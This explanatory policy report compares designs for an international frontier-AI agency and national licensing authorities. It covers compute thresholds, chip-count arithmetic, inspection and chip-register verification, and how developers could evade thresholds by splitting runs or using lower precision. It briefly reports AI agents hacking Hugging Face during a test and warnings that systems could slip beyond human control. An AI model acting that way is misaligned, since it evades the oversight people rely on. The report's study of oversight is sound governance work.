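# Requiring states to run a national frontier AI licensing authority before they join an international agency

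## What does it mean to require a national AI licensing authority?

In proposals for an international AI agency, a national licensing requirement is a rule that a state must run its own regulator for the most capable AI models before the agency will admit it or vouch for it. No such agency exists as of December 2026. In the simplest version, the agency writes safety standards and each state's regulator (the national authority) applies them to the companies on its territory. The agency checks the national authority but does not supervise companies itself. If a developer skips a required test, the national authority orders it to stop, fines it or withdraws its permission. If the authority ignores the violation, the agency raises it with the state.

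The work is divided this way partly because a state can legally force a data centre to admit inspectors and can prosecute a company director, and few governments would give those powers to foreigners. An agency could hardly employ enough people to follow every developer in every country, but it could send a team to examine each regulator. In civil aviation, an international body already audits the national regulators that oversee airlines, and the proposal for an International AI Organization borrows this design. The drawback is that the agency learns about a company's conduct mostly through a government, which may have its own reasons to judge that company favourably.

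### What a licence would cover

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that are at or near the leading edge of capability and can pose serious risks to public safety. A program that only reads X-rays is not general-purpose, however well it reads them, so it falls outside the definition. Because the leading edge moves, a regulator cannot work from a fixed list of products.

A developer produces a model in a training run, in which computers process a vast body of text and other material and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Engineers measure the size of a run by counting its arithmetic operations. One operation, such as multiplying two numbers, is a FLOP. Here, the term refers to the total number of operations in a run, not the number per second.

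A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Suppose a law sets it at 10^26 FLOP, and a single AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. One chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or roughly 8,000 years, to reach the threshold. A cluster of 25,000 chips would take 10^7 seconds, a little under four months. Thresholds appeal to regulators because a cluster that size needs a large building and a lot of power, so an authority can find out about a training run before the model exists. However, a threshold measures how much computation a developer uses, not how dangerous the model is. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a threshold that once covered every worrying model starts to miss some.

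A licence is prior permission from a national authority, which can attach conditions to it, suspend it or withdraw it. A developer must wait for the authority's decision, which may be a refusal, whereas a reporting rule would let it proceed once it had filed its paperwork. The authority could require a licence before a training run starts, before the finished model goes on sale, or at both points.

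### Entry condition, duty and certificate

The phrase "members must have a licensing authority" can describe three different arrangements. As an example, the invented state of Lorvania has two large data centres, one ambitious developer and no AI regulator.

Suppose first that the requirement is an entry condition, so a state must have a licensing authority before the agency admits it. Lorvania applies without one, and the agency turns it down. Before Lorvania can join, its parliament must pass a licensing law, its government must hire people who can judge a safety evaluation, and the agency must verify that both have happened. The advantage of this timing is that a government will usually do more to get something it wants than to keep it. But while Lorvania drafts its law, its developer keeps training models outside the system, and the agency has no right to inspect them. And if Lorvania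 never much wanted to join, the condition gives the agency no leverage over it.

Now suppose Lorvania can join first, on the condition that it sets up the authority within two years. It must report to the agency and admit its auditors from the first day. Three years later there is still no authority, because the government changed, the budget fell through and the developer has friends in the ministry. Lorvania is in breach, but it already has its vote and any other benefits of membership. The other members, some of which may also be behind schedule, must decide whether to punish it.

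Jurisdictional certification is the agency's finding that a state's laws and enforcement meet the agency's standards. It certifies the state, not its companies. Suppose Lorvania does build its authority, passes an audit and receives the certificate. Four years later, a new government cuts the authority's staff from 80 to 12, and the authority begins to approve every application within a week. The agency audits again and withdraws the certificate. Lorvania remains a member and keeps its vote, so losing the certificate is only an embarrassment unless other states attach consequences to it. Lorvania's developer would be in serious trouble if they refused to sell advanced chips to uncertified states or kept out models trained there.

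A blueprint can combine these by having the agency admit only states that already hold a certificate. It would then have to settle whether a state that loses its certificate also loses its seat. If the founding treaty doesn't cover this, Lorvania has to meet the condition only on the day it joins.

### How the question reached governments in 2026

In September 2026, after a run of incidents, heads of government signed a request for states to consider an international AI institution. That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI.

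The same day, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched an appeal, which Finland's president published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions can draw on expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

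Such an institution would do much of what the agency in this scheme does. But the signatories set no terms for joining it, and they mention neither licences nor national regulators. Mandatory testing does suggest a regulator of some kind in each country, since somebody must have the power to require it. The signatories' trigger is also based on what a model can do rather than on a compute threshold. A regulator can estimate operations from the size of a data centre and the length of a run, but it needs skilled testers to assess capabilities.

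Counts of the signatories vary. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish president's announcement, gives 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch. This matches the published names, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The 20 countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The list stayed open to other leaders, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

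The two leading AI powers both stayed away, but their positions differ. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Hours after Trump spoke, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the UK as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* described him as on a collision course with Trump.

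Licensing itself came up the next day, 23 September, at the UN Security Council. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and vice-chair of the scientific panel (The Brussels Times, *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026), told the council that AI companies themselves admit catastrophic risks. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for frontier AI licensing. Three executives also briefed the council, amid warnings that AI systems could soon "slip beyond human control" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026): Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. According to Aguirre's summary, they called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. A company can do all of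 that and still decide for itself when to train and release its systems, which a licensing requirement would prevent.

Aguirre went further than Bengio's main request and demanded that every country immediately license AI systems before development and again before release, and bar from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements. Aguirre wants each state to do this whether or not an international agency requires it, whereas making licensing a condition of joining an agency would give a reluctant state a reason to start.

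In Washington, by contrast, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September, and Trump signed it too. In a critical opinion piece, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that under the document each company's board handles its own audits, and that no public body would receive reports or punish a breach. If that reading is right, the commitment omits the public body that a licensing requirement would make compulsory.

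### The Paris Declaration and the British plan

The closest governments have come to using the language of national authorities is in a text signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Élysée, the French presidency, published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but this report uses the title given by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine governments signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta. The United States and China did not sign.

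The signatories commit to ensure strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. In legal usage, "competent" means that a body has power over the matter, not that it is skilled. "Recognized" lets a national authority adopt standards written by another body, which could be an international agency. The commitment therefore outlines two layers of the scheme, with national authorities overseeing companies and room for shared standards above them.

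The Paris Call does not provide for an agency to check the national authorities. The signatories do not say what powers a competent authority must have, whether it must issue licences, or by when a state without one must create it. Governments did not have to show that they had such an authority before signing. The signatories agree only that it is worth exploring whether an international mechanism for reporting incidents would help. The developers make more concrete promises to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Even so, the French safety group CeSIA said that the text lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). That seems fair, as the text sets no penalty for a signatory that does nothing.

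Neither the September Call nor the Paris Declaration contains an entry condition, so a government in Lorvania's position could have signed both without employing any AI regulators.

In the newest initiative, the UK plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee about the plan on 30 November and read out a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models". Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, has the transcript. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.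 Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

Independent experts who can check a developer are not the same as an authority that can refuse it permission, and the announcement mentions neither licensing nor conditions for joining the compact. Britain intends to seek international agreement first and introduce dedicated AI legislation afterwards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of parliament are pressing for stronger domestic oversight. An entry condition would require the national law before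 membership. Unless ministers found licensing powers in existing laws, Britain could not meet such a condition on the day of signing, even though it is the compact's sponsor.

A strict condition would also complicate the diplomacy. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British effort needs both the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. If the text included an entry condition, Burnham would be asking Trump to accept a licensing authority at home before joining a kind of body that Trump has already rejected.

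## Which proposals require a national authority, and how firmly?

Of five prominent designs for an international AI agency published between 2023 and 2025, none would deny a state membership for lacking a licensing authority. The two strictest tie the requirement to trade instead. Under one, a state with inadequate regulation gets no certificate, and its AI products lose access to foreign markets. Under the other, such a state cannot import advanced chips.

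### The International AI Organization, step by step

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest blueprint, a plan for an International AI Organization (IAIO). Most of its twelve authors were academics, and two worked at Microsoft. The plan covers civilian AI, meaning everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence use. The authors left those systems out because private companies were doing most of the leading work and because arms control tends to be slow.

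The 2023 proposal assumes that regulators in the leading AI states have already begun to oversee developers, and that national systems will probably combine licensing, or a close substitute, with legal liability. This was a guess at the time, but it came partly true in the United States in June 2026, when the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this a de facto licensing scheme.

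The leading regulators would then help other governments set up "mirroring regulatory agencies or capacities". They would share best practice, lend technical experts and work out which technical information is safe to pass on. For Lorvania, the scheme would begin with an offer of help. The words "or capacities" would allow a state to spread the work across existing ministries. The authors prefer a single agency, partly because without one a legislature would have to write separate standards for each use of AI instead of delegating some of that work.

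Meanwhile, governments and civil society groups would negotiate minimum standards. These would focus on dangers every state wants to avoid, chiefly threats to public safety. The plan anticipates disagreement about privacy among the European Union, the United States and China, and doesn't require them to resolve it.

Next, "a group of aligned states" would found the IAIO, which would work with national regulators on standards for data centres, AI companies and the regulators themselves. The proposal includes an international body because, even if every state had a regulator, it would be unclear whether the rules matched or whether states were applying them successfully.

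Before certifying a state, the IAIO would check whether it had written the international standards into its statutes and could reliably enforce them. Lorvania would fail the enforcement check after its staff cuts, which left only 12 people to apply a good law. Under the proposal, the IAIO would probably also look at results, much as the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, rates countries on 11 outcomes. Other states would enforce certification through their trade laws, by restricting imports of AI products from uncertified states and exports of chips to them.

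Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set the milestones and governments to settle the IAIO's structure within six months of it. As a precedent for that pace, they cited the 1944 convention behind the civil aviation body, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month. The summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, but it did not lead to an IAIO.

### A condition for the certificate, not for membership

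The IAIO proposal says little about membership and leaves open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private bodies. One of its models is ICANN, the private non-profit that manages the internet's domain names. The proposal also notes that certification needs no special treaty powers, because states would conform in order to trade. If the IAIO were a non-profit, Lorvania might have nothing to join and would only apply for a certificate.

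There would still be a board, and a seat on it would be worth having. Trager and colleagues want it to include states with frontier developers, states without them, technical experts and civil society. They also suggest giving the most advanced AI states more say, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does by reserving board places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. They don't make any of these seats depend on certification, so Lorvania could help write the standards even while it failed to meet them.

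Admitting states that don't yet have a licensing authority may be sensible. The authors expect less advanced states to resent being excluded from decisions about a technology that affects them anyway, and a state that helped write a standard may be more willing to adopt it. The risk is that a government with no intention of regulating could argue for weaker rules. An entry condition would exclude that government, but it would also exclude governments that want to regulate and haven't yet managed to.

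The plan is also less firm about licensing than its reputation suggests. Trager and colleagues say only that the IAIO "could" write standards that oblige states to license AI development. They sketch licences for large models, the companies that train them and data centres, but present these as one approach among many and want governments to have flexibility over the mechanism. A state that relied instead on mandatory testing and heavy legal liability might still earn a certificate, if the IAIO judged this met its standards.

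Even the monitoring need not be national, since a state could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf. The state itself would need only a law that adopts the standards and a working way to punish companies that break it.

### Why leave the companies to national regulators?

Trager and colleagues worry most about company secrets. Testing a model properly may require much more than typing in questions, because some tests need access to the model's internal numbers or to the environment in which the developer trained it. An inspector with that access could learn the company's algorithms, data preparation methods and training settings, and take that knowledge home. Somebody could also break into the inspectorate's computers and steal the model, since a copy of the file works as well as the original.

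According to the IAIO proposal, leaks would be likely if an international body scrutinised the most advanced companies. The proposal cites historical work suggesting that states used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets. Under the plan, the national regulator acts as a "firewall" that sees the sensitive material and gives the IAIO only what it needs to judge the regulator.

Some secrets could still get through the firewall, because the agency needs technical knowledge to write good standards. Suppose the licensing threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a company finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation. A model that used to take 2 × 10^25 FLOP now takes 2 × 10^24 and falls below the threshold. The agency should then lower the threshold, but by asking for the change, the national regulator would reveal that someone has made a breakthrough.

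Trager and colleagues have partial answers to this. A regulator can estimate how efficient training has become by comparing a model's test scores with the computation used to train it, without seeing the algorithm. As long as only one company knows the new method, supervision by its own government may be enough. The agency could also adopt a standard on a state's recommendation without hearing the technical reasons, although they admit this would be less persuasive.

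The paper also draws on how the IAEA learned to handle intelligence after the Gulf War, when the discovery of hidden nuclear sites in Iraq showed how much it had missed. The IAEA limited access to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements, punished breaches and let governments brief the director general in private. According to the paper, such measures should help, but leading states will still sometimes withhold information that the AI agency needs.

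The argument from speed is weaker. Speed is a good reason to keep enforcement in national hands, but it has little bearing on who should do the inspecting. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where rival powers can argue for months, while a national regulator could order a company to stop a training run the same day. But an international inspector could find the violation and phone the national regulator that afternoon. If the regulator doesn't want to act, the IAIO can only threaten to withdraw the state's certificate, which is unlikely to be quick.

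Sovereignty matters mainly because it is likely to affect what governments will sign. Trager and colleagues note that inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would instead have to start with the few countries that have the most advanced technology, which are also the best placed to refuse.

### The case for international inspectors

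The best argument for outside inspectors is their credibility. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to a lift company's regular checks. A sign in the lift saying that the building's owner had inspected it would be less reassuring. Trager and colleagues quote the remark to support their optional monitoring service, but it is also an argument against the rest of their plan, because in the standard version of the IAIO a government with a large stake in its AI industry inspects that industry and vouches for it.

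*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) suggests that it could be useful for an international institution to carry out inspections, because this would reduce suspicion between states and the potential for conflict. A state is unlikely to be reassured by a national regulator that answers to a government it distrusts.

Still, states have been slow to let inspectors in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that the IAEA agreed its model text for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets. AI companies would share that fear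 and have at least as much money for lobbying.

A lot depends on what inspectors have to see. Belfield suggests that they could visit only the largest clusters of chips, pick chips or racks at random, and check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring features. Remote checks could reveal even less. In one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. If the chip fails to answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

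None of this requires access to a company's algorithms, so the objection about secrets is much weaker for hardware inspections. It is still strong for tests of the models themselves, because counting chips can't show whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the tests that might show this can require deep access. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that government testing institutes may be able to run such tests only on models developed in their own jurisdiction, and would then need to recognise each other's results.

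This points to a split in which international inspectors check the hardware and national authorities test the models. Belfield describes the two kinds of agency as points on a spectrum, and Trager and colleagues' proposal already falls partway along it. They suggest that the IAIO could track the location and ownership of AI chips, as the IAEA helps to track nuclear material, and use this information to judge whether states are following the standards. If Lorvania's authority reported one modest training run but the chip register showed enough new chips for ten, the IAIO would have reason to ask why. Without a register, it would rely heavily on what Lorvania chose to report.

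A split of this kind looks better than either pure version, but it depends on the hardware checks working. Martin and Kelly (2026) are optimistic in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, that rules can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. That would help a national authority as much as an international inspectorate, so it doesn't settle which should do the work.

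### Do rival powers want the same thing?

Trager and colleagues have their own doubts about the comparison with aviation. They note that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have broadly compatible interests in civil aviation and atomic power. For example, the states with nuclear weapons all want to keep other states from acquiring them. The permanent members' interests diverge more in AI. A government might try to use the IAIO's monitoring to learn what a rival state's best companies can do, and the rival would try to prevent that. Trager and colleagues are therefore unsure whether the IAIO should belong to the UN.

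They don't regard the problem as hopeless. In a footnote, they list interests that the five permanent members share, including preventing global catastrophes and keeping smaller actors from using AI to threaten them. These interests are large, but a government can want to prevent a catastrophe and still prefer that the other side bear the restrictions.

One way around this is for a club of friendly states to set its own standards. The authors think a club would form faster and its members would share more information and trust each other's judgements. But states outside the club would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate or to follow them, and the most worrying developer might be in one of those states.

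Events since 2023 haven't removed the doubt. Trump's speech in September 2026 rejected the whole idea of international control, and Brookings published *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. There is some interest in a common institution, though OpenAI and the Chinese government have backed different ones. In May 2026, OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg. China had formally proposed its own international AI organisation in July 2025. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog discusses China's initiative and argues for a treaty-based body that would harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance.

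### How the other designs compare

Belfield describes four institutions that could reinforce one another. National regulators would oversee large training runs. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common safeguards and monitor compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement would control exports of the most advanced AI chips. The United States and its allies could eventually train frontier models in a joint project.

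The national regulators would first require companies to give notice of large training runs, and then to assess the risks. Belfield writes that this could in time become "preapproval", which amounts to a licence for each run. Regulators could also decide whether a finished model was safe enough to release. Belfield expects this to develop over years and doesn't require the full version at the start.

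The requirement becomes firm for imports of advanced chips. States without an "IAIA-certified frontier regulation regime" would not be allowed to import them (the IAIA is the proposed agency). This is nearly as strict as a condition for joining the agency, because a state must satisfy the agency first, but it governs access to chips rather than membership.

Belfield words this requirement in three ways, however, and anyone turning the proposal into a treaty would have to choose between them. The phrase about a certified regime comes from the paper's abstract. In the main discussion, the agency must have found the state compliant with its safeguards, which follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule on exports of nuclear material. In a table of phases, the state only has to participate in the agency. Under that loosest version, Lorvania could order chips as soon as it joined, even if its regulator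 had no staff.

Belfield also raises the objection that such an agreement would unfairly divide states into those allowed to have the technology and those that are not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, might resent losing access to them until they had an effective regulator. Belfield replies that American export controls already restrict chips worldwide, and that the agreement would at least give states a way to get the restrictions lifted.

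**The Conditional AI Safety Treaty.** After reviewing earlier proposals, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty that would require developers who exceed a compute threshold to undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and judge the audit results. Unlike the IAIO, the treaty would ideally cover military systems too.

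The proposal doesn't list a safety institute among the things a state must have before it signs. It assumes a network of institutes and cites a suggestion that "regional" ones could help states that lack their own. That assumption was shaky even for China, which the proposal treats as essential to the treaty, along with the United States. When the proposal was written, China had no official national institute, only five organisations that did similar work between them.

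A safety institute may also have no legal power to stop anyone. The paper's abstract gives the network authority to pause development, but the detailed provisions leave the pausing to governments: "States parties will bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions". In practice, each state would need a national body with the power to halt a training run. States would take on that duty by joining, and the paper doesn't describe the body.

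The institutes might also struggle to make the judgement the treaty requires. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that evaluations could not yet act as a "certification" that a system is safe. A licensing authority would face the same difficulty, because it would probably rely on many of the same tests.

**CIGI's framework convention.** In 2024, the Canadian think tank CIGI published a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues for a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. In a framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, states first agree on broad aims and institutions, then fill in the details through further agreements called protocols. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise it, the CIGI proposal lists nine possible protocols. Only an international joint laboratory could develop models whose risks exceeded a "tolerable" level, and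 nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed.

Because of the agreement's form, Lorvania could sign up to the aims first and learn later what they required of its regulators. Any obligation to create a licensing authority would come later, if at all. This makes it easier to bring in doubtful governments, but some of them may never accept the protocol that contains the difficult requirements. The joint laboratory also takes the riskiest permitted work away from private companies, which leaves national authorities to deal with the less dangerous models.

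**MIRI's draft agreement.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research group that regards superintelligent AI as a probable cause of human extinction. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP "must be approved and monitored by coalition authorities", and smaller ones would need no permission.

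Trager and colleagues give the same figure, 10^24 FLOP, as an example of where licensing might begin. A training run slightly above it would need a licence under their plan but would be illegal under Scher and colleagues' plan. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so their limit would have ruled out training it.

Under MIRI's *Summary*, the coalition would approve the permitted runs, so the design includes no national licensing authority. States would still have to gather sufficiently large clusters of AI chips together and monitor them, watch the supply chain, help others verify how the chips are used, and take domestic measures that let others verify the limits on research. A technical body of the coalition would coordinate those research measures. A state would probably need a competent office for this work, but the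 office would mostly keep track of hardware.

Scher and colleagues base this on more than distrust between governments. They argue that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, a licensing authority cannot reliably tell a safe frontier training run from a dangerous one, and auditing its procedures won't change that.

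A licensing authority can, however, put the burden of proof on developers and refuse every application that fails to meet it. Scholefield and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that does roughly this by asking developers for affirmative evidence of safety. If nobody could supply the evidence, licensing would have the same effect as a ban. But the authority would have to keep refusing companies important to its country's economy, year after year. If the ban were written into the treaty, a government that wanted to make an exception for one of them would have to break the agreement openly.

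| Proposal | Status of a national authority | What the state must have | When it must have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Condition for a certificate | Laws that adopt the standards and the capacity to enforce them | Before certification |
| Belfield | Condition for chip imports | A regulatory regime that the agency has certified, on the strictest wording | Before it imports advanced chips |
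| Scholefield and colleagues | Assumed, with a duty to enforce | Access to a safety institute and the power to pause development | After joining |
| CIGI's framework convention | A later duty at most | Whatever the protocols specify | After joining, if a protocol requires it |
| Scher and colleagues | Absent as a licensing body | Measures to monitor chips and enforce limits on research | After joining |

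The proposals without a firm condition tend to be the ones that most need reluctant states to join. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, and Scher and colleagues put the two countries in charge. An entry condition that either country failed would stop the project from starting. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely, and can therefore propose a stricter condition.

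Applying the condition to every state also has a practical drawback. Belfield expects that international oversight of frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. A universal entry condition would oblige most governments to set up a licensing authority before any developer in their country had a reason to apply for a licence. Conditions on certificates and chips mostly affect states that want to sell advanced AI or build large data centres, where a licensing authority would have work to do.

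Such conditions work only while someone controls the benefit. Belfield relies on the most important suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment being in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and expects this to last for the foreseeable future. But the restrictions would also give excluded states a reason to smuggle chips, develop their own or find training methods that need fewer. If Lorvania succeeded in any of these, it could keep training models without a regulator.

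## What would the authority license, and what powers would it need?

Trager and colleagues sketch three licences for a national authority to issue: one for each large model, one for the company that trains it, and one for the data centre that supplies the computing power. The argument for requiring licences comes from a slightly earlier paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that developers might need a government's permission to release a frontier model, and possibly to train one. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

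Proposals for licensing frontier AI start from three problems. A model can have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted or noticed in testing. Once the public can use it, the developer has trouble preventing misuse. Because a model is a file, a thief can copy it and pass it on. In each case a fine would come after the damage, and it could not recover a stolen copy.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences only for the riskiest activities, where weaker measures such as voluntary certification or after-the-fact penalties looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive, but models have become far more capable since then, which weakens that concern.

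They compare a licence for release to the approval of a new drug, which a company can't sell until it has been properly tested. They compare a licence to train to the rules for experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain pathogens must register with the government, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. The pathogen comparison seems the closest, because a laboratory can cause an outbreak without selling anything.

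### Models, companies and data centres

The model licence would apply above a compute threshold, for which Trager and colleagues give 10^24 FLOP as an example. Before training starts, the company would send the authority a description of the training method, data and hardware. The company or an outside assessor would evaluate the risks. The authority would be able to check that the training run took place on the declared hardware. After release, it would also regulate access to the model, for instance by requiring protection against forbidden retraining or copying of the model's weights (the internal numbers that make it work).

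The paper doesn't list grounds for refusing a model licence. Anderljung and colleagues would grant a release licence to a developer that shows it meets a set of safety standards, and let it keep the licence only while it keeps meeting them. Belfield suggests that a training run should not go ahead if regulators can't be assured that its risks are low enough.

Firms would need a company licence to train models with more than a certain amount of computation, though Trager and colleagues give no figure. An applicant would have to show that its systems are secure, that it follows guidance on sharing models and that it has obeyed the rules in the past. Refusing a company licence is more serious than refusing a licence for one model, because it bars the company from all large training runs.

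A lot would depend on how much security the authority required. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. An authority that required that level in 2024 would have had to refuse every applicant.

The data-centre licence would apply to sites above a certain capacity, such as 1,000 specialised AI chips. Operators would have to account for all the chips they buy from manufacturers, protect models from attackers, and report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes. They could not supply computing power to an unlicensed company or project. An operator that broke these rules would face penalties and might lose its licence.

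Reports from data centre operators give the authority a second source of information. If a company hides a training run, the operator should still report it. This check is much weaker when the same company trains the model and runs the data centre. Google, for example, trains frontier models in its own data centres, so an authority would need to inspect them or compare Google's power use and chip purchases with what it had declared.

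### Do 1,000 chips and 10^24 FLOP match?

The data-centre threshold should be low enough that nobody can train a model that needs a licence in a building that doesn't. Whether it is depends on how long a run takes:

time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, a thousand chips perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second. They would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, 10^25 in about 290 days, and 10^26 in about eight years.

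Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when the proposal appeared in 2023, runs at roughly that speed. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the same 16-bit arithmetic. The table repeats the calculation for both speeds, still at 40% use, and adds the number of chips a developer would need to finish within 100 days.

| Size of run | 1,000 chips at 10^15 | Chips for a 100-day run | 1,000 chips at 2.25 × 10^15 | Chips for a 100-day run |
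|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 290 | 13 days | 130 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 2,900 | 129 days | 1,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.9 years | 29,000 | 3.5 years | 13,000 |

The two example thresholds don't match. A developer with 130 of the newer chips could spend a little over three months training a model that needs a licence, in a data centre far too small to need one. The authority could lower the data-centre threshold to about 130 chips, but then many small operators would need licences. Or it could raise the model threshold to about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is what 1,000 of the newer chips can do in 100 days.

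With a model threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the mismatch is reversed. A centre with 1,000 newer chips would need a licence, but it would take three and a half years to finish one run, and few developers would wait that long. Licensing such small centres still makes it harder to split a run between sites. If the data-centre threshold were 13,000 chips, two unlicensed centres with 6,500 each could finish a 10^26 run in 100 days. At a threshold of 1,000, the developer would need at least 13 unlicensed centres to do the same, and would probably lose some speed by moving data between them.

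Trager and colleagues anticipate that training runs may be split across clusters. They suggest that regulators consider the distance between clusters and the speed of their connections, and they expect data centres' reports to help reveal split runs. But only licensed centres would report, so an authority would need another source, such as a register of chip sales, to find a run spread across smaller, unlicensed ones.

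They also suggest defining data centres by total operations per second instead of by the number of chips. A limit of 10^18 would equal 1,000 of the older chips or about 440 of the newer ones, so it wouldn't loosen every time Nvidia released a faster chip. The law would have to specify the type of arithmetic, because the B200 can perform about twice as many operations per second in a less precise 8-bit format. A developer that trained in that format could halve the times in the table.

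### Thresholds go out of date

The faster training becomes more efficient, the sooner a compute threshold becomes outdated. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates the efficiency gains between 2019 and 2025 in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han combined each year's published training recipe with each year's public data and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7.

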